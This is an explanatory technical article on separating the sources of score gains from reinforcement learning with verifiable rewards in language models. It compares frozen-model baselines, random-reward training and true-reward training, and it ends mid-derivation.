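# Random-Reward and Frozen-Model Controls for Attributing Reinforcement-Learning Gains in Language Models

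## What is being attributed when reinforcement learning raises a score

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on its own answers. The model attempts a question several times, an automatic checker marks each attempt right or wrong, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. The method suits tasks that a program can check, mainly mathematics problems with a known final answer and code that comes with tests. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open models, introduced RLVR under that name as the last stage of training, after finetuning on example answers and then on preferences between answers.

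Suppose a model answers 50% of a benchmark's questions correctly before RLVR and 75% after. Any of several parts of training could have produced the 25-point gain. The checker supplied information about which answers were right. The weights went through perhaps hundreds of updates, which may have effects whatever the reward. The model trained only on mathematics prompts in one template. It may also have learned the output format. A grader that looks for the final answer inside a box will mark a correct answer outside the box as wrong, so a model can gain points by learning to put its answers in the box.

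Researchers try to separate the possible causes of a higher score by comparing the trained model with the starting model, and with a copy of the starting model trained the same way but on random rewards.

### From sampled answers to a weight update

In each round of RLVR, the current model generates a group of responses (rollouts) to each question in a batch, choosing words with some randomness so that the responses differ. The checker extracts the final answer from each rollout, compares it with the answer key, and returns a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For code, it runs the program against the tests. The reward depends only on the outcome, so two quite different solutions that end in the same answer earn the same reward.

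The algorithm then has to turn these rewards into a direction for the weights. Most public experiments on random rewards use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second model, typically about as large as the first, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO avoids that expense by comparing each rollout with the others for the same question. The result of the comparison is the rollout's advantage:

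advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

In an example from *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), four rollouts receive rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0. The mean is 0.5, and so is the standard deviation, computed by dividing by four rather than three. Subtracting the mean from each reward leaves 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of 1, −1, 1 and −1. The algorithm then raises the probability of the tokens, or word fragments, in the two rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it for those in the other two. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so a faulty step in a solution that ends well is reinforced as much as a sound one.

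If only one of the four had been correct, the mean would be 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. That success would have an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58, so a success gets a larger advantage when successes are rarer.

A group with equal rewards gives no update, because no rollout did better or worse than the mean. Some versions of the training loss also penalise drift from the starting model, and that term can still move the weights a little. Under a true reward, questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong therefore contribute nothing. Some variants discard groups with equal rewards. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses one that keeps a group only if it has at least one correct and one incorrect rollout.

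If coin flips had produced those same four rewards, the arithmetic would be identical and the weights would move just as they did before, but toward two rollouts picked by chance. With a fair coin and groups of four, seven in eight groups would have unequal rewards and so produce an update. Training on random rewards therefore does change the model, and it takes an experiment to find out how that affects the score.

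### Elicitation, sharpening and learning something new

Elicitation means making a model reliably use an ability it already has. Changing the prompt is sometimes enough. According to the blog post *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model with about 7 billion parameters, performed 19.4% better when its evaluation prompt was meaningless placeholder text. The model's weights did not change and the placeholder text contained no mathematics, so the model must already have had the ability it used to answer the extra questions.

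Sharpening is a more specific effect that shifts probability toward responses the model already favours. For example, a model might answer a question correctly 40% of the time and give each of three wrong answers 20% of the time. If training moves all the probability onto the most common answer, accuracy on that question rises from 40% to 100%, even though the model received no information about which answer is correct. On a question where the most common answer is wrong, the same shift reduces accuracy to zero.

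In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) formalize this idea. They define sharpening as any process that tilts a base model toward responses with a higher "self-reward", a measure of the model's certainty that needs no outside feedback. The simplest such measure is the log-probability that the model assigns to a whole response. They accept that sharpening cannot create information that the model lacks. It can still raise scores, because finding the most probable response is computationally hard, while computing the probability of a given response is easy. A model can in that sense contain a good answer that ordinary sampling seldom produces.

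A model would have learned something new if it could now solve problems that no reasonable amount of prompting or resampling would have let it solve before. This boundary is not sharp. Mao and colleagues point out that the answer to a well-posed mathematics problem already follows from the question, so training changes whether the model can work it out. RLVR also learns from the model's own samples. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) ties its success to whether the starting model already puts enough probability on the desired behaviour. If a group has no correct rollout, all its rewards are equal and the checker cannot single any out.

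Some RLVR gains may be more than elicitation, because many small selections over a long run might add up to something the starting model could not do. One reason to doubt this is that some models do better than the starting model on a single attempt after RLVR, but no better when each gets many attempts, which is what sharpening alone would produce. Wen, Liu and Zheng (2026) trace this pattern back to the development of GRPO.

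### The three basic arms

The standard experiment has three arms, an arm being one condition of a controlled comparison.

| Arm | Weights updated | Trains on the prompts | Reward depends on correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | No | No | No reward |
| Random reward | Yes | Yes | No |
| True reward | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The frozen model is the starting model with no weight updates. It is tested with the same questions, prompt template and grader as the trained copies, and its score is the baseline for measuring any gain. The true-reward arm trains a copy of the starting model using rewards from a checker. The random-reward arm uses the same starting weights, algorithm, training prompts and number of steps, but assigns rewards at random. Usually, each rollout has an equal chance of getting a 1 or a 0, regardless of its content.

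Going from the frozen model to the random-reward arm adds the training process, and going from there to the true-reward arm adds information about which answers are right, but only if nothing else differs. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, kept every other experimental detail constant when they swapped one reward for another. Gao (2026), in *What Does “True Minus Random” Estimate?*, worked mostly with a small simulator in place of a language model, and also gave all arms identical problem batches and random-seed schedules so that no arm could score higher by drawing easier problems.

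The design lets the training responses vary between arms because each model trains on its own rollouts. Once the first updates differ, the models learn from different responses to the same questions. A true reward therefore changes both the labels and, over time, the responses being labeled.

Other bad rewards would work less well as this control. A reward for wrong answers still depends on the answer key, and a reward for putting something in a box still depends on what the model wrote. Nathan Lambert, a co-author of *Spurious Rewards*, wrote in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* in May 2025 that, of the rewards the group tested, only the random one yields advantages independent of the response's content.

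### Placebos and control tasks

This design resembles a drug trial with an untreated group, a placebo group and a treated group. The untreated patients correspond to the frozen model. The placebo group corresponds to the random-reward arm because both go through the whole procedure without the active ingredient, which in reinforcement learning is information about correctness.

The placebo analogy is imperfect because random rewards change a model's weights, whereas a sugar pill is chemically inert. Sham surgery is a closer match because the surgeon makes an incision, which can itself have effects, and omits only the step that is supposed to cure. In medicine, subtracting the placebo group's improvement from the treated group's gives the effect of the drug only if everything else about the treatment helps both groups equally. The equivalent condition is not guaranteed to hold for a language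 model.

A second precedent is probing, which researchers use to study what language models represent internally. They freeze a model and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a property from the model's activations, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. High accuracy could mean that the model encodes parts of speech, but it could also mean that the probe learned the task from its labelled training examples.

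*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes comparing a probe's accuracy on a real task, such as part-of-speech tagging, with its accuracy on a control task. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary is given a random tag from the same set of 45 part-of-speech tags and keeps it wherever the word appears. These tags have no linguistic content, so a probe can get them right only by memorising each word's tag. The paper calls the gap between the two accuracies the probe's selectivity.

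A linear probe on the representations of ELMo, an early language model, reached 97.2% accuracy on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network, which is a more flexible probe, reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Accuracy on the real task alone would not have shown that the second probe could memorise arbitrary tags nearly as well as it could predict real ones.

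Mao and colleagues explicitly link random rewards to Hewitt and Liang's control. Both methods remove the information from the training signal and measure how much of the score remains. Hewitt and Liang's tags are random but fixed, so a probe can memorise them, and a high control score counts against the probe. Random rewards are drawn afresh each time, which leaves nothing to memorise. If accuracy still rises, the reward did not teach the answers, which suggests that the gain came from abilities the model already had. Mao and colleagues therefore use random-reward training to measure how far a model can improve without being told which answers are correct.

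*Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested the assumption that control-task accuracy reflects only the probe, by running the same control task on a model with random weights. Accuracy dropped substantially, so the control score had also depended on the model's representations. A random-reward score likewise depends on the starting model and training setup, and there is no reason to expect it to carry over to another model or setup.

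### Why the attribution matters

The random-reward arm matters because random rewards can raise scores. In 2025, Shao and colleagues found that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for true rewards. With random rewards, models from the Llama and OLMo families mostly gained little or got worse.

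A researcher who ran only the true-reward arm on the Qwen model would have credited all 29.1 points to the checker. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* therefore recommends that future work test several model families and include spurious-reward baselines as diagnostic controls.

Answer keys, test suites and more careful graders take money and effort to build, and they are worth building only if the information in the reward drives the gain. Gao's simulator compares the true reward with a majority-vote reward, which needs no answer key because it rewards the most common answer in the group the model generates. Switching to the true reward added 0.7 percentage points when the simulated model's most common answer was right on 80% of problems, and 34.8 points when it was right on 35%. These figures come from a toy model and are not forecasts for any real system, but the direction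 is plausible, because a checker has little to add where the model's most common answer is usually right.

The Qwen result has no settled explanation. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, lists three competing explanations and leaves the question open. One is contamination, meaning that benchmark questions or answers were already in the model's earlier training data. The review also notes that any reward can look useful on benchmarks older than the model. A team that picks its reward by the score on such a benchmark may be choosing among rewards that make no difference.

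Attribution also affects what developers can expect from spending more on reinforcement learning. Shao and colleagues took their results as further evidence that RLVR, at least at the compute scales of open-source work, brings out abilities latent in the starting model rather than teaching new ones. If that held everywhere, more RLVR could bring a model closer to the limit set by those latent abilities but could not raise that limit.

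Lambert agreed that the results favoured what he called the "Elicitation Theory" of post-training, but he doubted that it would hold for much larger runs. He guessed that OpenAI had put 1–3% of total compute into post-training for its o1 model and 10–30% for o3, though he said he had no evidence for these percentages. He expected such scaling to produce new behaviours eventually. The public random-reward experiments cover open models of about 1 to 32 billion parameters, mostly on mathematics, so they cannot show whether the theory holds for runs of that size.

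## The frozen model: measuring what was there before training

A frozen model's score can vary with the sampling and evaluation settings. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) measured 49.6% on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B with ordinary sampling, and 69.0% with a lower temperature, which makes the model favor likely tokens more strongly at each step. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar et al., 2025) reports 64.3% for the same weights, using settings tuned to the model.

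The choice matters because both the total gain and the null effect are calculated by subtracting the frozen score. Shao and colleagues reported a frozen score of about 49%, which rose to roughly 78% after training with true rewards and roughly 70% with random rewards. If the frozen score is 64.3% instead, the total gain shrinks from 29 points to about 14, and the null effect from 21 points to about 6. Random rewards then account for less than half of the gain, down from nearly three quarters. The gap between the two trained copies stays at about 8 points because it doesn't depend on the frozen score. This arithmetic assumes that the trained copies would score no higher under the better settings, which may well be false.

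### What moves the score

The prompt template is one cause. A chat template wraps a question in markers that make it look like a turn in a conversation, and a base model has had little or no training on those markers. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran Qwen and Llama models on MATH-500 with and without the official template. They scored each version using greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, and also by averaging over 16 sampled answers. The template sharply lowered the scores of both Qwen base models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

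Wu and colleagues then repeated the random-reward experiment and compared the training curves with the frozen model's greedy score without the template. Most of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain only brought it back to that score. They think the model was largely adapting to the template and that the answers it recovered came from memory. The claim about memory implies contamination, which needs separate evidence. Dropping the template can also lower the baseline for instruction-tuned models, which Hochlehnert and colleagues found lose accuracy without one.

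Decoding settings also affect measured accuracy. Across nine models and three mathematics benchmarks, Hochlehnert and colleagues saw accuracy vary by up to 15 percentage points with temperature and by up to 8 with top-p, a setting that cuts off the least likely tokens. Their models reached better peak accuracy at higher temperatures, whereas Karan and Du's base models did much better at a lower temperature. This difference may be because all nine of Hochlehnert's models had already been trained on worked reasoning. A short token limit also lowers accuracy, because a response that stops before its final answer counts as wrong.

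Some of the variation is noise. AIME 2024, a competition set that many of these papers use, has 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs on sets that small.

The last step, extracting the final answer from the model's text, can also distort the comparison. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) scored the same stored outputs twice. The first scoring used extractors copied from public code, several of which look for an answer box. The second used a single extractor that accepts a clearly stated answer inside or outside the box. On 500 multiple-choice science questions, one RL-trained 7-billion-parameter model's gain over its base was 30.6 points with a box-only extractor and 9.8 with Lyu's. The base model had often written something like "the correct answer is B", which the box-only extractor gave no credit.

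Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and three multiple-choice benchmarks, 82% of the gain measured with the public extractors disappeared in this way. Asking for the box in the prompt only lowered that share to 79%. However, the training was on mathematics, but these benchmarks were not. On MATH-500 and another free-form mathematics set, both models boxed 96–97% of the answers that Lyu's extractor could find, and the format gain was close to zero. Almost none of the gain came from format on a 32-billion-parameter pair trained with a different recipe.

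### Matched settings or best settings

Researchers run the frozen model in two ways, depending on what they want to measure. To measure how much training changed the score on a given test, they run it with the same template, temperature, token limit and extractor as the trained model. The difference in scores then includes any gain from learning the test format. To measure how much training added beyond what was possible without it, they give the frozen model the best prompt and decoding settings they can find.

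Suppose a trained model scores 75%, the frozen model scores 50% under the same settings, and a better prompt lifts the frozen model to 65%. Training raised the score by 25 points on that test, but prompting alone could have produced 15 of them. A paper that reports only the 25-point gain may lead readers to assume that all of it required training.

If the frozen model is tested with its best settings, the trained model should be too, or the comparison will understate what training added. Hochlehnert and colleagues tuned the settings for each model separately and scored all of them with the same software. On MATH-500, frozen Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 64.3%, and three RL-trained versions scored between 76.5% and 79.4%. Frozen Qwen2.5-7B scored 64.6%, and its two RL-trained versions scored 77.9% and 83.9%. RL therefore still added 12 to 19 points when the frozen models were carefully tuned. It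 did much less for a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned from a larger model's reasoning. Most RL-trained versions of that model were not significantly better than their starting point. The comparison included no model trained on random rewards, so it doesn't show how much of the gain from random rewards would remain under the same testing.

### Seven papers and their baselines

In a 2025 essay, *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call Into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked the baselines in seven widely shared papers. They compared the score reported for each starting model with the score in the official Qwen releases or in Hochlehnert and colleagues' tables. They concluded that in most of the seven papers, the reported baseline was so low that the size of the improvement was unclear. In "quite a few cases" the trained model did worse than the properly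 measured starting model.

*Spurious Rewards* was one of the seven. Baobao Algorithm Notes, in *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, a secondhand summary of the essay, lists the others with the suspected fault in each. Two of them fall at or below the corrected baseline on this account:

- *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* trains a model to be more certain of its own outputs. Its base model had trouble with the answer format on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With the usual boxed format, the untrained model scored higher than the trained one.
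- *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* also rewards the model's own certainty. Its trained model did not beat the official score of the base model when that model saw a few worked examples first.

According to the summary, unsuitable temperatures were the problem in three more papers: *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, a paper on entropy minimization, and the paper on VeriFree, a method that trains without an answer checker. For the seventh, *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, the summary notes that the starting scores were lower than others have observed and suggests that settings such as temperature and prompt style may have differed between the baseline and the training runs.

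The one-example paper reported that training on a single problem raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on MATH-500 from 36.0% to 73.6%. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 51.7% for the frozen model, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points over three runs. With their baseline, the gain falls from about 38 points to about 22, which is still large.

The complaint about temperature generalizes less well than the others. According to the summary, temperatures near zero lowered several baseline scores, but Karan and Du's base models gained 8 to 19 points on MATH-500 from a lower temperature. Evaluators therefore have to find the best temperature for each model.

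Chandak and colleagues compared each paper's score for its trained model with a frozen-model score that someone else had measured, without rerunning either model. Better settings might have raised the trained score too. Some of their comparisons were also between a frozen model that had worked examples in its prompt and a trained model that had none, which they concede is not fully fair. Rerunning both models would have settled the question, but that requires the trained weights, which they ask researchers to release with future papers, along with individual outputs. The essay is good evidence that the reported gains were poorly supported, but it does not establish that they were zero.

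### Worked examples, opening words and votes

Few-shot prompting is the easiest way to improve the frozen model's performance. The prompt includes a few solved problems before the real question, which show the model what a complete answer looks like and where to put the final result. Chandak and colleagues call this a "no-cost baseline" and argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat it.

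Choosing a frozen model's first word can also raise its accuracy. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a copy they had trained using GRPO, on 120 AIME problems. Training raised accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%, and the trained model nearly always opened with "Alright". Forcing the frozen model to begin with that word raised its accuracy to 13.2%, or 35% of the gain from training. The frozen model wrote everything after that word, but Zhang and colleagues chose the word after seeing the trained model's responses, so this baseline is a weaker guide to what someone could have achieved without training.

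Majority voting runs the model k times on a question and submits the most common final answer. It needs no answer key. Suppose the frozen model gives the right answer 60% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise. A vote over five samples is right 68% of the time, and a vote over 25 samples about 85%. If the right answer comes up only 40% of the time, the same votes are right 32% and 15% of the time. (Voting is a harder test than pass@k, which counts a question as solved if any one of the samples is correct.)

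How much voting helps on a benchmark depends on how often the most common answer is correct. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined this using 64 samples from Qwen2.5-3B for each MATH-500 question. The most frequent answers were generally correct, the rare ones were mostly wrong, and those of middling frequency could be either. This pattern favours voting on MATH-500, but a harder benchmark would presumably have more questions whose answers fall into the uncertain and mostly wrong groups.

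Voting can also help test whether training only moved probability onto the answers the frozen model already gave most often. If so, a majority vote over many samples from the frozen model should match the trained model's score, and voting should add little to the trained model's own score.

### Sampling from a sharpened distribution

Sharpening can be done without training, by raising the probability of each response to a power and rescaling the results to sum to 1. Suppose three possible answers have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Raising each to the fourth power gives 0.0625, 0.0081 and 0.0016, and dividing by their sum, 0.0722, gives new probabilities of about 0.87, 0.11 and 0.02. Accuracy on the question rises from 50% to 87% if the first answer is correct, but falls from 30% to 11% if the second is correct and from 20% to 2% if the third is.

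Karan and Du apply this operation to whole responses. If p(x) is the probability that the frozen model writes response x, their target is the power distribution:

new probability of x = p(x)^α ÷ sum of p(y)^α over all possible responses y

They found that α = 4 worked best. Lowering the temperature is similar, but it sharpens one token at a time, which can lead to a different choice. In an example adapted from theirs, a response can open with token a, which has one likely continuation, for a total probability of 0.40, or with token b, which has two continuations of probability 0.25 each. At the temperature equivalent to α = 2, the weights for the first token are 0.40² = 0.16 for a and 0.50² = 0.25 for b, so b is favoured. Squaring the probabilities of whole responses instead gives 0.16 to a and 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125 to b, so a is favoured. The power distribution thus gives less weight to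 openings whose probability is spread over several less likely continuations. If both continuations of b ended in the same answer, a majority vote would pick that answer, while the power distribution would still favour a.

Nobody can compute the sum over all possible responses, so Karan and Du approximate the target with Metropolis–Hastings sampling, a standard technique. The program generates a block of 192 tokens, picks a random position in the response so far, and has the model rewrite everything from there on. It then keeps or discards the rewrite according to how probable the two versions are under the target, correcting for how likely the model is to generate each. It makes ten such attempts before adding the next block, and uses no answer key at any step.

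For comparison, they trained the same models with GRPO on the MATH dataset's training problems, using the code from *Spurious Rewards*. HumanEval, the second benchmark below, tests the ability to write short Python programs, which that training did not include.

| Model and benchmark | Frozen, ordinary sampling | Frozen, low temperature | Frozen, power sampling | GRPO-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
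| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH-500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

On MATH-500, power sampling gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B 87% of the gain it got from training. Lowering the temperature, which takes little extra compute, was enough for 19.4 points of power sampling's 25.2-point gain. The Phi results are weaker evidence about RL in general, because that training run barely improved the model on mathematics and made it worse at code.

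Later tests on other models were much less favourable. Zhang and colleagues ran the same sampler, with the same α and ten rewrites per block, on two Qwen3 base models and a Llama model. The sampler added 2.4 to 3.5 points on MATH-500, and the RL-trained models remained about 10 points ahead. For Qwen3-4B-Base, it recovered 18% of the gain from training. The results differ partly because Zhang and colleagues' ordinary sampling already used a temperature of 0.6, so their baseline included some of the benefit that Karan and Du had counted as a gain. Power sampling added 3 to 8 points on MATH-500 when measured from Karan and Du's low-temperature scores.

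On AIME, where solutions are longer, power sampling gave no consistent improvement over greedy decoding. On the 2024 problems, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 16.7% with greedy decoding, 9.6% with power sampling and 23.1% after RL. The sampler may partly explain this. Under power sampling, the share of AIME responses with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and more responses ended in repetition. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, point out that the original method picks its rewriting positions uniformly, so it wastes computation where the next token is nearly certain and explores too little at the few points where solutions diverge.

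A further experiment suggests that sharpening does not fully explain the gain, at least for this model. Zhang and colleagues generated the AIME responses with Qwen3-4B-Base but substituted the trained model's top token wherever the two models' top choices differed, about 4% of the time. Accuracy rose to 18.4%, which recovered 90.5% of the gain from training. When they kept the same opening word but used the frozen model's own top choice at those points, accuracy reached only 14.7%. The frozen model's top choices there were the wrong ones, so sharpening its token distribution at each step could not have closed the gap.

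### When the frozen model uses more compute

Power sampling with Karan and Du's settings generates about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling for an average MATH-500 response of 679 tokens. This multiple grows in proportion to response length, so at the same block size a 2,000-token response would require generating about 26 times as many tokens. Voting over k samples takes k times as much compute as generating one answer. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, list mismatched budgets between trained models and baselines among the main reasons to doubt reported gains.

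Karan and Du answer the objection about compute by including the compute used in training. They estimate that power sampling over a set of questions generates about as many tokens as one pass of GRPO over a set of the same size with eight rollouts per question. The comparison is therefore reasonable for a benchmark that researchers run once. But training happens once, while power sampling uses extra compute on every question, so training would soon take less compute overall for a model with many users. Faster samplers narrow the difference. *Power-SMC* (2026) targets the same distribution with a method that runs 7 to 40 times faster, and it matched or beat the original on 13 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark.

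Even when each model gets one attempt, the two can use very different numbers of tokens. On the AIME problems, Zhang and colleagues' trained model wrote an average of 6,504 tokens per response, and the frozen model wrote 3,248. Part of the effect of RL was to lengthen responses, and a comparison at equal token counts would give the frozen model about two attempts for each attempt by the trained model.

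Whether the frozen and trained models need equal compute budgets depends on the purpose of the comparison. Someone deciding whether to pay for RL needs equal budgets, with training costs spread over the expected use. For attribution, the frozen model can use extra compute, because if it can produce and select a correct answer without outside help, it did not need RL to do so. This holds only if the procedure uses no information about the correct answers. Voting and power sampling use none when they run, but a researcher who tries many prompts, temperatures or values of α on the benchmark and reports the best result has used the correct answers to choose the settings. Tuning on separate questions avoids this, and the trained model's settings and checkpoint need the same precaution.

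## The random-reward arm: what it removes and what it leaves in place

The random-reward arm tests what hundreds of weight updates do to a score when the rewards are uninformative, which a frozen model cannot show because its weights never change. After the model generates a group of rollouts, the training program flips a fair coin for each one and records a reward of 1 for heads and 0 for tails. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines a random reward the same way, as a 50:50 draw that is independent of both the prompt and the response.

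The two trained arms should share the same starting weights, questions, number of steps, optimiser, sampling settings and number of rollouts per question. They also need the same seed schedule, the list of random seeds that fixes the question order and sampling noise, so that they generate identical rollouts at the first step.

### Why a reward for wrong answers is not random

A reward for wrong answers still depends on the checker and carries as much information as the true reward. Suppose four rollouts would earn true rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. Rewarding wrong answers gives them 0, 1, 1 and 1, so the advantages change from about 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58 to −1.73, 0.58, 0.58 and 0.58. The update is the true-reward update with its sign reversed, so anyone who knew the rule could recover the original by reversing the sign again.

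Mao and colleagues trained a checkpoint of OLMo-2, an open 7-billion-parameter model, for 50 steps with rewards based on the checker and then for 450 steps with coin-flip rewards. Accuracy on arithmetic problems rose by an average of 28.0 points when the first 50 steps rewarded correct answers, and fell by 7.7 points when they rewarded wrong answers. With coin flips throughout, it fell by 4.0 points. Each condition had only five runs, too few to establish how large the differences are. Neither mixed schedule is a random-reward control, because the checker influenced the first 50 steps and, through them, the rest of training.

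### Swapping the checker

Mao and colleagues prove a precise version of the claim that random rewards contain no information about correctness. If two random-reward training runs have the same starting weights and the same random draws, their weights are identical at every step, even if the second run uses a different checker, such as one with a scrambled answer key.

The proof is a coupling argument, which compares two random processes by feeding both the same random draws:

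1. Both runs start in the same state. The state includes the weights, the optimiser's memory and the state of the sampler.
2. The same state, question and sampling draws produce the same responses.
3. The rewards depend only on the coin flips, which the runs share, so the rewards are the same.
4. The update depends only on things that already agree, so both runs reach the same new state, and the argument repeats for the next step.

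With true rewards, the argument fails at step 3, because a different answer key would change the rewards.

Real experiments do not share draws between two runs in this way, but the result still applies. If every set of draws leads to the same weights under either checker, then each outcome has the same probability under both. A 20-point gain on MATH-500 from random rewards would therefore have been just as likely if the training program had used a nonsensical answer key.

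Mao and colleagues avoid the simpler claim that the trained weights contain no information about the answer once the question is known. A mathematics question determines its answer, so the claim would be true of any model, including one trained directly on the answer key.

The theorem holds only if the checker does not influence any part of the training procedure. Dropping questions the model always gets right would break this condition, as would stopping when accuracy peaks, keeping the best-scoring checkpoint, or adjusting the learning rate in response to accuracy. Picking the best of several finished runs also uses the checker, although a choice among eight runs conveys at most three bits of information. The program may select questions during training if it uses a criterion other than correctness, such as length. It may also record accuracy during training, as long as doing so does not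 affect later updates or random draws.

The theorem takes the settings chosen before a run as given, so it covers the run but not the choice of settings. Mao and colleagues chose their learning rate and one other setting after an exploratory sweep of 1,224 runs. Their later random-reward runs received no feedback about correctness, but scored evaluations had helped select the procedure those runs followed.

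The theorem also does not establish that the starting model already had all the ability it shows after training, because a model can still learn from the questions and its own responses. The theorem does not rule out a consistent direction of change either. For example, a majority-vote reward steadily pushes the model toward its most common answers, even though it uses no answer key and swapping the key would leave the training unchanged. We need a separate argument to show that coin-flip rewards have no such direction.

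### Why the average gradient is zero

For each response, let the score S be the gradient of the response's log-probability, which is the direction in which to move the weights to make that response more likely. Before clipping or any other adjustment, the gradient for a group of G rollouts with advantages A₁ to A_G is

g = (A₁S₁ + A₂S₂ + … + A_G S_G) ÷ G

For a fixed set of responses, the gradient averaged over the coin flips is exactly zero, whichever responses are correct. In the earlier example of four rollouts, rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0 gave advantages of 1, −1, 1 and −1. Swapping the zeros and ones reverses the sign of every advantage, and therefore of the gradient. A fair coin produces both patterns equally often, so their gradients cancel on average. Of the 16 possible outcomes of four flips, 14 form seven such pairs, and the other two give every response the same reward and therefore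 produce no gradient.

With a biased coin, the two patterns in a pair are not equally likely, but each rollout's expected advantage is still zero, because every rollout has the same expected advantage and the advantages in a group always sum to zero.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, approach the same point by adding errors to the true reward. If the program flips each true reward independently with probability e below ½, and computes advantages by subtracting only the group mean, the expected gradient is 1 − 2e times the true one. Flipping 10% of the rewards therefore leaves 80% of the expected gradient. At e = ½, where each flipped reward is a coin toss, the formula gives zero.

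### Why individual updates are not zero

The average update can be zero even though most individual updates are not. In a group of two rollouts with scores S₁ and S₂, treated as ordinary numbers, the two coins agree half the time and the gradient is zero. Otherwise the gradient is ±(S₁ − S₂) ÷ 2, so its average square over the coin flips is (S₁ − S₂)² ÷ 8. Because scores average to zero over the model's own responses, the expected value of (S₁ − S₂)² is twice the expected value of S², and the variance of the gradient is one quarter of the expected value of S².

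Mao and colleagues give the general result for a fair coin:

covariance of g = (a_G ÷ G) × F, where a_G = 1 − 2^(1−G)

F is the Fisher matrix, which extends the expected value of S² to many weights. It measures how strongly the model's response probabilities change when the weights move in each direction. a_G is the average squared advantage. Dividing by the standard deviation makes this average 1 in any group with unequal rewards, and it is 0 in a group with equal rewards. All G coins land the same way with probability 2 × (½)^G = 2^(1−G), so a_G = 1 − 2^(1−G). For G = 2, a_G is ½ and the multiplier is ¼, as in the example.

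The multiplier a_G ÷ G is about 0.219 for groups of four and 0.124 for groups of eight, so gradients from the smaller groups have about 1.76 times the variance. In one small study by Mao and colleagues, 5 of 15 random-reward runs with groups of four gained more than 10 points, compared with none of 15 with groups of eight. In their larger exploratory sweep, the share of runs that gained was nearly the same for groups of four (11.4%) and groups of eight (10.9%), so the multiplier predicts scores poorly.

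Because F depends on the model and the question, so does the spread of the updates. Random rewards move the weights most in directions to which the model's own responses are sensitive. They differ from true rewards in having no direction in common across questions, which Wilson and colleagues confirmed by comparing the gradients from different questions on Qwen3-4B-Base. On questions where the model's majority answer was right, the average cosine between two gradients was 0.022 under true rewards and 0.0003 under random ones, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 no relation. (Their random rewards came from a bell curve instead of a coin.)

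A cosine of 0.022 is small, but its effect grows with the batch size. The sum of unrelated gradients grows with the square root of their number, while a shared component grows in direct proportion to the number. By Wilson and colleagues' formula, the sum of true-reward gradients from 256 such questions would be about 2.6 times as long as the sum of 256 unrelated gradients of the same size.

### How zero-mean updates can change average behaviour

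Random steps that cancel on average can still raise or lower average accuracy, because accuracy is not a linear function of the weights. The average rises where the accuracy curve bends upward and falls where it bends downward. Suppose a single weight w sets the chance of a correct answer through the S-shaped curve 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−w)). At w = −2, where the curve bends upward, the chance is 11.9%. A step of +1 raises it to 26.9% and a step of −1 lowers it to 4.7%. If the two steps are equally likely, the average is 15.8%, a gain of 3.9 points. At w = 2, where the curve bends downward, the chance is 88.1%, and the same two steps give an average of 84.2%, a loss of 3.9 points.

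With many weights, the expected change in a smooth measure of behaviour f after one step is approximately

(η² ÷ 2) × trace(H × C)

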